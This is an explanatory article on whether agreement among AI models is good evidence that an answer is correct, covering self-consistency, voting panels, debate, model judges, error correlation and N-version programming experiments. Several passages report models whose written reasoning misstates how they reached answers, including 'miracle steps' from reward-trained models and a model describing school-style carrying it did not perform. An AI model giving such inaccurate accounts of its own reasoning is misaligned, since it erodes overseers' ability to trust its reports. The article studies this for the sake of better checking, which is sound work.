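# When AI models agree on answers but reason differently: what agreement is worth as a check

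## What cross-checking compares

Cross-checking means comparing the outputs of several artificial intelligence (AI) models, or several outputs of one model, to decide whether to trust an answer. People do it because they often can't verify an output directly, either because there is no answer key or because an expert's time costs too much. If three models return the same diagnosis, their agreement seems to confirm it, much as agreement among three doctors would. How strongly it does so depends on what else the outputs have in common.

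Most of these models are language models, programs that continue a given text. As OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains, they learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to predict one word at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software can always take the most probable word, or it can pick one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. With sampling, the same question can produce a different text on each run, and one different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different answer.

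Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and "written reasoning" means the same thing. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a car park holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive. The model writes that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5, rather than just giving the answer 5. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning in general as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. A chain of thought looks like such steps, but they may not follow logically, and they may not have produced the answer.

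An AI model produces text with a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that uses billions of stored numbers called weights. For each input, the network computes further numbers at every stage, called activations, which it uses to get from the question to the next word. Training sets the weights, starting from random values called the seed. Two models with the same data, design and training recipe but different seeds end up with different weights. An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs someone combines into one answer.

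### Four forms of cross-checking

The simplest form of cross-checking uses only one model. In self-consistency, a method introduced by Wang, Wei and colleagues, the user prompts a model to write out its reasoning, samples many complete outputs (40 per question in their main experiments) and takes the most common final answer. The method compares only the final answers, not the reasoning that led to them. It rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim about faulty reasoning, which is that wrong paths are likely to be diverse and lead to random errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes the usual rationale slightly differently. In its version, an uncertain model gives different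 answers on different samples, so agreement is evidence of correctness. The first rationale is about how many lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while the second is about the model's own uncertainty, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

A panel puts the same question to different models and takes a vote. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) calls this a heterogeneous ensemble, as opposed to a "self-ensemble" of one model sampled repeatedly, which cannot draw on the strengths of other models. The hope is that different models make different mistakes. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses a simple rule based on this idea, that a prediction is likely correct if two out of three models of different design agree on it. More elaborate panels weight the votes. In *A Jury,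 Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) estimate the reliability of nine small models from how they agree and disagree across many questions, without using any correct answers. A model with estimated reliability π gets a weight that rises with the logarithm of π/(1 − π). The method assumes that the models err independently given the true answer. When the models are unanimous, which is when the panel looks most convincing, the weights have no effect. The method returns the shared answer and leaves the question out of its reliability estimates, because a unanimous answer doesn't help distinguish one model from another.

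*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) is more cautious about panels. It treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults, and disagreement as a strong reason to investigate. In its example, a wrong translation had already been accepted, and the error was discovered when a second model, tried because of cost, gave a different result.

"Debate" refers to two rather different procedures. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest in which two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that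 an expedited service takes two weeks. The rules allow both agents to open with the same answer, but their agreement carries no special weight. The evidence for an answer is that an opponent with every incentive to expose a flaw has failed to do so, and this depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the same procedure with either a human or a weaker model as judge.

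The other procedure aims at consensus. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) has several copies of a model answer separately, then shows each copy the others' responses and asks for an updated one, usually with three copies and two rounds. The paper motivates this with the example of a student who finds the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 by treating it as a right triangle, then again using the law of cosines, and grows more confident when the results match. Some versions stop once the agents agree. In *SLMJury* (2026), debate ends as soon as three agents agree, or after five rounds, when a majority vote decides. By then each agent has seen the others' responses, whereas neither of the student's calculations drew on the other.

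In the last form, one model judges another's answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of this method. Its judge, a large language model (LLM), picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer with the help of a reference solution. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also includes judges that examine the steps of an argument or the actions of an AI agent carrying out a task. A judge's approval is a kind of agreement, but the judge reads the answer before giving its verdict, whereas the members of a voting panel answer without seeing each other's work. Unless the judge has a reference solution or some other outside source, it can check the answer only against what it learned in training.

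Commercial products mix these forms. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes two features that the company added in March 2026 to Researcher, its research tool for office users. With Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. With Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model write separate reports, and a judge model summarises where they agree and where they diverge. Microsoft tells customers in its user guide that they can then choose between the reports "with higher confidence". That confidence is meant to come partly from agreement, so it matters what the reports agree on.

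### Three levels of agreement

In an invented example, someone asks three models whether 1,001 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. All three correctly output "not prime".

Model A's written reasoning tests small primes and reaches 1,001 = 7 × 143. Model C's written reasoning alternately adds and subtracts the digits to get 1 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 0, which is divisible by 11, so 1,001 is too. This test works because 10 is one less than 11, so powers of 10 alternately leave remainders of 1 and −1 when divided by 11. Model B's written reasoning is that 1,001 reads the same in both directions and that palindromes are never prime.

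All three give the same final answer. The written reasoning of A and C differs, but both arguments are sound. Each finds a real divisor, so either would be enough alone, and a slip in A's division would not affect C's digit sum. B is right by luck. Given 101, which is both a palindrome and prime, B outputs "not prime", while A and C output "prime". A tries 2, 3, 5 and 7, finds that none of them divides 101, and can stop there because 11 times 11 is more than 101. C's digit test gives 2, which rules out only 11, so C has to try the remaining small primes as well.

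B's rule is harder to catch because it often gives the right answer. Any palindrome with an even number of digits has an alternating digit sum of zero, so it is divisible by 11, and the only prime among them is 11. Someone who tested the three models on four-digit palindromes would never see them disagree. Even among the 90 three-digit palindromes, only 15 are prime, so B would match A and C on the other 75. Models can therefore agree on a long series of correct answers even when one of them is using a false rule.

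Real models produce reasoning like B's. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators read solutions with correct final answers from a small model, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with rewards only for correct final answers. They sorted the unsound solutions into six types. One is numerical coincidence, which they illustrate by crossing out the two 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which happens to be right. In another, very close to B's case, the model tries a few examples and then asserts a general rule. In the type they call miracle steps, the argument wanders and then the correct expression appears without a derivation.

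A cross-check that only counts votes cannot detect any of this, because it doesn't use the models' reasoning, but some cross-checks do. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) combines the same three models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in two ways. The first is a majority vote. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 acts as arbiter. It receives the three models' votes and anonymised reasoning, and is told to weigh the arguments rather than defer to the majority. Such an arbiter could reject B's argument about palindromes if it recognised that the rule is false.

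Agreement can also be scored at each level. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread, so that a score of 1 means every output gave the same answer. For the outputs that gave the most common answer, it then lines up their claims in order and uses another language model to estimate how far each claim implies its counterpart. A, B and C would score 1 for their answers and probably score poorly for their reasons. So would A and C without B, though neither made a mistake. A low reasoning score therefore can't distinguish two valid proofs from one valid proof and one mistaken one.

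The remaining level is internal computation, the arithmetic on activations that produces the output. A may write "I divided by 7" when its network in fact recalled the factorisation 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, which appears in many texts. A network that divides and one that recalls could both produce that sentence. They would give different results on 8,981, which equals 7 × 1,283, because few texts mention that number and there would be little to recall. A and C could also write two different proofs while both networks drew the answer from the same memorised fact, so the proofs would not be independent evidence for the answer. Each proof would still hold for anyone who checked it, but a reader who did not check would be wrong to count the difference between them as extra evidence.

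Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a gap of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the same model in detail. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Recall and inference can also look different inside a model. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers found activations for Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced these with activations for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Recalling a memorised answer would not require that middle step. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures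 only a fraction of the computation and that a person needs hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

Mang and colleagues probed their model's internal computation from the outside by making it answer without written steps and checking its 64 highest-ranked candidate answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of questions, depending on the problem set, and for 83% of problems with miracle steps. They suspect the model had memorised answers, in which case the written derivation may contribute little. Wang (2026) goes further in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a position paper arguing that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in the path of its hidden activations and treat the written text as a partial view of it. The paper makes exceptions for tasks that force a model to work through explicit steps. Experiments are needed to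 determine how far written reasoning can stand in for the computation behind it.

Cross-checking usually compares final answers. A few methods also compare written reasoning, and almost none examine internal computation. The value of a shared answer as a check depends on how likely the models were to share a wrong one. When models agree on an answer, how does a difference in their written reasoning or internal computation affect that value?

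## What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. When they pick the same option on a question, either both are right or both have made the same mistake, so the value of their agreement depends on how often each happens.

Suppose the two models' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the other's chance of making one. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, two mistaken models pick the same one a third of the time, which is 1.33% of all questions. The models therefore agree on 64% + 1.33% = 65.33% of questions, and 64 ÷ 65.33 = 98.0% of their shared answers are right.

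If the models' errors are correlated, they tend to fall on the same questions. The correlation ρ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same questions. For two models with accuracy a, the chance that both are wrong is (1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a). With a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.39, the second term is 0.39 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 6.24%, which raises the chance that both are wrong from 4% to 10.24%. Each model still gets 80% right, so the chance that both are right rises by the same amount, to 70.24%.

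When two models are both wrong, they may also favour the same wrong option. If they choose the same one 60% of the time, instead of one third, they share a wrong answer on 0.6 × 10.24% = 6.14% of questions. Adding the 70.24% that both get right, they agree on 76.38% of questions, and 70.24 ÷ 76.38 = 92.0% of their shared answers are right.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
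| Both right | 64.0% | 70.2% |
| Both wrong | 4.0% | 10.2% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Same answer, right or wrong | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Share of shared answers that are right | 98.0% | 92.0% |

Wrong agreements rise from 2% of all agreements to 8%. The correlation alone would lower the share of agreements that are correct from 98.0% to 95.4%, and the higher coincidence rate alone would lower it to 96.4%. The models also agree more often, on 76% of questions rather than 65%, so someone who watched only the agreement rate would think the check had improved.

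Before anyone consults the second model, the odds that the first is right are 4 to 1. Agreement raises them to 48 to 1, a factor of 12, if the models' errors are independent, but only to about 11.4 to 1, a factor of 2.9, if their errors are correlated. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the second model agrees if the first is right divided by the chance that it agrees if the first is wrong. If the second model always copied the first, the ratio would be 1 and agreement would not change the odds.

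### Larger panels

The usual argument for asking more models is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters who err independently, each right with the same probability p. As Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, write it for N voters, the majority is right with probability

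Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than N/2,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i voters are right. If p is above one half, this probability climbs towards 1 as the panel grows. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 89.6% of the time, five give one 94.2% of the time and eleven 98.8%. If p is below one half, the same arithmetic works in reverse. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and adding more makes it worse.

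Correlated voters carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The standard correction comes from survey sampling. For k voters with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question. If the k voters are independent, the variance of that share is the variance of one vote divided by k. A correlation of ρ between voters multiplies this by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The effective number of votes is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance. At ρ = 0.39, three voters count as 1.7 independent ones, ten as 2.2 and thirty as 2.4. Adding more voters never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here.

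The formula is a good guide to when a panel has stopped gaining information, but it does not give the probability that a majority is right, because it matches only a variance and reduces the pattern of shared failures to one number, ρ. Panels with the same ρ can have quite different voting records, depending on which questions the voters fail together.

### Uneven difficulty is enough

Voters can make correlated errors without influencing one another. Software engineers learned this in the 1980s from studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Engineers had hoped that programs written in isolation would fail independently, as worn-out hardware parts roughly do.

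*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, models the best case for independent failures, in which programs are drawn at random from a large population of programmers who don't communicate. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of the population whose programs fail on it. Two programs drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their overall chance of failing together is the average of θ² over all inputs. If their failures were independent, that chance would be the square of the average of θ. The actual chance exceeds this by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

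Suppose that two programs each fail with probability 0.05 on 80% of inputs and 0.8 on the other 20%, which are the hard ones, and that their failures are independent on any particular input. Each program's average failure rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20. If their failures were also independent across all inputs, both would fail together at a rate of 0.2² = 0.04. The actual rate is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.002 + 0.128 = 0.13, more than three times as high. Someone who doesn't know which inputs are hard can infer from one program's failure that the input is probably hard, which raises the chance that the other program also fails from 20% to 65%.

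Voting hardly helps here. A single program fails 20% of the time and a majority of three fails 18.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% if failures were independent. A majority of five does slightly worse than three, at 18.9%, and the failure rate of very large panels returns to 20%, because they are almost always right on the easy inputs and almost always wrong on the hard ones. Condorcet's condition holds on average, since each program is right 80% of the time, but it fails on the 20% of inputs where most programs are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions worked best. They also proved that voting helps on average if no input makes more than half of the population of programs fail.

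The value of agreement differs just as sharply between inputs. If the output is a yes or a no, two programs that are both wrong on an input must give the same answer. A shared answer is then right 85% of the time overall, but 99.7% of the time on the easy inputs and 5.9% of the time on the hard ones.

Even slight variation in difficulty between inputs matters when a system must be very reliable. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen under their model.

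The same reasoning applies to repeated samples from one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič treat these samples as independent for any given question and show that ρ is then the variance of the model's success rate across questions, divided by p(1 − p), where p is its average success rate. In the example above, ρ is 0.09 ÷ 0.16 = 0.56, which limits repeated sampling to 1.8 effective votes. "Difficulty" is meant broadly in both cases. A question can be hard for a population of language models because it needs a long calculation, or because the web pages they all trained on contain the same error.

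### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known test of whether real programs behave like this came a year later. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to evaluate fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, from simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked without discussing the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

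Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict about 127 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that programs shared appeared at both universities, so having different teachers didn't keep the programmers from making the same mistakes.

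Some programs failed on the same inputs because several students had made the same mistake. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Another shared mistake was forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of it and another only 37 times, since their overall algorithms differed, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

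Programs with different mistakes also tended to fail on the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced correlated failures to apparently different logical errors. They attributed the correlation to special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty in various parts of the solution. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that some of these faults were in totally unrelated parts of the programs. Voas and Kassab, in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* (1997), describe the same finding as common failures in "completely distinct algorithms". For example, one program might compare cosines, which barely change near 180 degrees, while another might omit the 180-degree case. These mistakes are unrelated, but radar data with three points almost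 on a line would expose both.

Advocates of N-version programming objected that the students' methods were casual and their testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students' programs were more reliable than those in the critics' published experiments, and that a NASA study of 20 programs, developed more in the way the critics recommended, had reached the same conclusion. An objection more relevant to agreement is that the experiment counted a joint failure whenever two programs both differed from the reference program, even if their wrong outputs didn't match. That count is right for a system that must produce a correct output, but too high for someone who relies on two outputs being the same, because two different wrong outputs would have revealed an error. The two-model calculation corrects for this with the wrong-answer coincidence rate.

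Voting helped despite the correlation. On average, a single program failed on 0.0007 of inputs and a vote of three failed on 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.000001. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reaches a similar view of the field. It finds that diversity brings some gain, that people disagree about how much, and that dependence in a particular system is hard to measure.

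*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. These systems write and test code using models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they worked from the original specification. Of the 69 programs requested, in three programming languages, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Programs written in different languages often shared failures too. Among such pairs where both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

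A vote protects well against one error-prone member but poorly against a mistake that several members share. Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups of three.

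In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured separately how differently programs are written and how differently they fail. They collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models, ranging from the old Claude 3 Haiku to DeepSeek-V3.2. Programs from different models were less alike than programs from the same model, with similarity scores in C++ of 0.55 and 0.76 respectively. But the programs still failed the same tests far more often than chance would explain. Voting among three or five programs gave only 43% and 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

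### Two readings of different reasons

We can inspect a program's algorithm, yet even there, using different algorithms did not guarantee different failures. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, so differences in written reasoning are weaker evidence that models reached their answers differently. People still draw conclusions from these differences, sometimes opposite ones.

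The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in a 1981 essay on what he called robustness that a conclusion becomes more secure when people reach it by independent routes. A long chain of argument fails if any step is wrong, while a conclusion with several separate derivations loses its support only if all of them are faulty. If three independent derivations each have a one in ten chance of being faulty, the chance that all three are faulty is one in a thousand. Wimsatt also warned of illusory robustness, where routes that look independent share an assumption. The calculation doesn't hold in that case.

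Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged the principle that more varied evidence confirms more strongly. In their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one answers yes 20% of the time whatever the truth is. Two yeses from the same source have probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 7.25. One yes from each of two such sources has probability 0.36² = 0.1296 if the hypothesis is true and 0.16² = 0.0256 if it is false, a ratio of only about 5.1. The single source provides stronger evidence because an unreliable source would seldom answer yes twice, so the repetition makes it more likely that the source is reliable.

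François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. A biased source that reports yes once will report yes again, so its second report adds nothing. With the same numbers, two yeses from one source have a ratio of 0.36 ÷ 0.16 = 2.25, while yeses from two separate sources still have 5.1, so varied sources again give stronger evidence. Claveau also found that when sources can be partly independent, more independence does not always bring stronger confirmation. A language model that gives the same wrong answer on every sample is much closer to Claveau's biased source than to a random one. That favours asking a different model, provided it doesn't have the same bias.

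The opposite view is based on the content of the reasons. Two models might both conclude that a contract clause is void, one because the parties signed before a certain law took effect and the other because they signed after. At least one argument rests on a false premise. The clause may still be void, but the two arguments can't both support that conclusion, so they shouldn't be counted as two confirmations. This applies only to reasons that contradict each other, and the two sound proofs that 1,001 is not prime are compatible.

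Models that give the same reasons can also be wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe groups of AI agents that converge on the same incorrect rationale. Their system finds the points where the agents' arguments diverge and has a model compare the evidence on each side. With small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, it beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average. Reading the reasons therefore helped to choose between competing answers, but this does not show whether different reasons behind a shared answer are a good or bad sign.

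### Which way the evidence points

A likelihood ratio shows what would decide the matter. Take only the questions on which two models agree, and call their reasons divergent if they differ by some fixed test. Then

odds that the answer is right, given divergence = odds before × P(divergence | right agreement) ÷ P(divergence | wrong agreement).

Divergence raises confidence if it is more common among right agreements than among wrong ones, and lowers it if it is less common.

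In the correlated case above, a shared answer is right 92.0% of the time, or about 11.4 to 1. Suppose that reasons diverge in 60% of right agreements and 30% of wrong ones. Divergent reasons then double the odds to 22.9 to 1, and the answer is right 95.8% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, divergent reasons halve the odds to 5.7 to 1, and the answer is right 85.1% of the time. Matching reasons have the opposite effect, lowering the figure to 86.7% in the first case and raising it to 95.2% in the second. Anyone who becomes more confident in a shared answer when the reasons diverge must therefore become less confident when they match.

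Either result is plausible, because models can come to share a wrong answer in different ways. If they learned the same misconception, they will probably give the same faulty argument for it. If they made unrelated mistakes that happened to lead to the same answer, or guessed and then wrote a justification, their arguments will usually differ. Unrelated mistakes are much more likely to coincide when there are four options than when the answer is a six-digit number. So for the same two models, divergent reasons could be a sign of error on a multiple-choice test and a sign of correctness on an open calculation. Divergence also varies among right agreements, because some problems have many valid solutions and others have one standard method that any competent solver would use.

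The ratio also depends on what counts as divergence. A test that flags any difference in method will flag the two sound proofs about 1,001. A test that flags only contradictions won't flag those proofs but will flag the two arguments about the contract. For the same set of answers, one test's ratio could be above 1 and the other's below it. Experiments that compare the written arguments behind shared answers can show which side of 1 the ratio falls on for a given test and kind of question, but only if someone knows which of the shared answers were right.

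## How often different models make the same mistake

The worked example of two correlated models used an error correlation of 0.39, measured on a panel of nine language models, and a wrong-answer coincidence rate of 60%, measured on a public leaderboard. Researchers have measured shared errors in several hundred models, including some released in late 2026. They agree that models fail together far more often than their accuracies alone would predict, but disagree about why.

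### Measuring shared error

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It depends heavily on accuracy, because accurate models often agree just by being right. On four-option questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 81.3% of questions. Two that are each right half the time agree on 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 33.3%.

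Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. It counts a match whenever two models are both right or both wrong, and then computes

(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches).

For independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected share of questions on which they match, meaning both are right or both are wrong, is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). For two equally accurate models, the resulting measure equals the correlation ρ. Like Knight and Leveson's count of joint failures, it counts two different wrong answers as a match.

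The wrong-answer coincidence rate is the share of joint errors in which both models give the same wrong answer. Comparing answers would miss these errors. The rate doesn't measure how often joint errors happen.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined these ideas in a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency:

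κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Each model gives every option a probability. The observed agreement is the chance that an answer drawn at random from one model's probabilities matches one drawn from the other's, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)/(n − 1), where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and n is the number of options. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would. If only the final answers are available, the chosen option counts as having probability 1.

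Suppose two models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of four-option questions, and two with 50% accuracy agree on 60%. κ is (0.82 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) = 0.04 for the more accurate pair and (0.60 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.40 for the other, even though the more accurate pair agrees more often. For the correlated models in the earlier example, which agreed on 76.4% of questions against an expected 65.3%, κ is 0.32.

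CAPA's expected agreement assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Real questions vary in difficulty, and some have one very tempting wrong option, so CAPA counts the extra agreement these cause as similarity between models.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of figures on how often models make the same mistake, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. Helm, which Stanford University runs, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. HuggingFace, a site that hosts openly released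 models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. There the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The rate was above chance for every pair of models on HuggingFace and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

Some pairs of models almost always agreed when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, for example, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

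On HuggingFace, the coincidence rate was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. On Helm, it was 2.2 points higher for models from the same developer, and about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, or more if the other model was also accurate. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore share more wrong answers than two less accurate models from the same company.

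Goel and colleagues found the same trend using CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy, especially among models further trained to follow instructions.

Part of this rise may come from the questions that accurate models still get wrong. These questions are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and either could lead unrelated models to the same answer. But Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend.

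### Panels and their best members

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the nine is still current. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes.

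All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of the 51, the judges also chose the same wrong label, so the panel was unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them. That compares with 63.1% on pairs that divided the panel, and with about 99.98% for unanimous verdicts from independent judges. When the judges wrote out their reasoning step by step before answering, their error correlation rose to 0.456 and the accuracy of the vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

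Checking only close votes would miss most of a panel's errors. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) applies Kohli's method to seven judges of candidate solutions. The panel made 569 errors, and in 370 of them at least five judges agreed. Replacing one judge with a separate verification signal improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points on 4–3 votes, but changing one vote can't overturn a wider majority.

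Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions without web access in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. They conclude that majority voting does not help. That seems too strong, since the models averaged 74.6% and the vote beat eleven of them. The vote lost to the four strongest models because the other eleven often made the same mistakes and could outvote them.

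Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively knew the answers. But 15 people guessing at random would do about as well, since the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7%.

The models on a panel can also be given the same evidence. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had 34 models answer 169 radiology questions, first unaided and then with a shared report on each question that software had compiled from a radiology reference. The reports raised the median share of models giving the most common answer from 85% to 97%, and the average share giving the correct answer from 74% to 81%. But the most common answer was correct on fewer questions, 149 instead of 153.

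Four questions is a small difference, but agreement rose sharply without making the majority more reliable. On 11 questions, the models moved closer to agreeing on a wrong answer. With the report, the majority still tended to be larger when it was right, with a median of 97% compared with 59% when it was wrong.

The table compares each vote with the panel's best member, and includes three further data sets on which Kohli repeated the test.

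| Panel and task | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, more plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, better of two responses (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Farajiamiri and colleagues, unaided | 90.5% | 87.6% |
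| Farajiamiri and colleagues, shared report | 88.2% | 91.1% |

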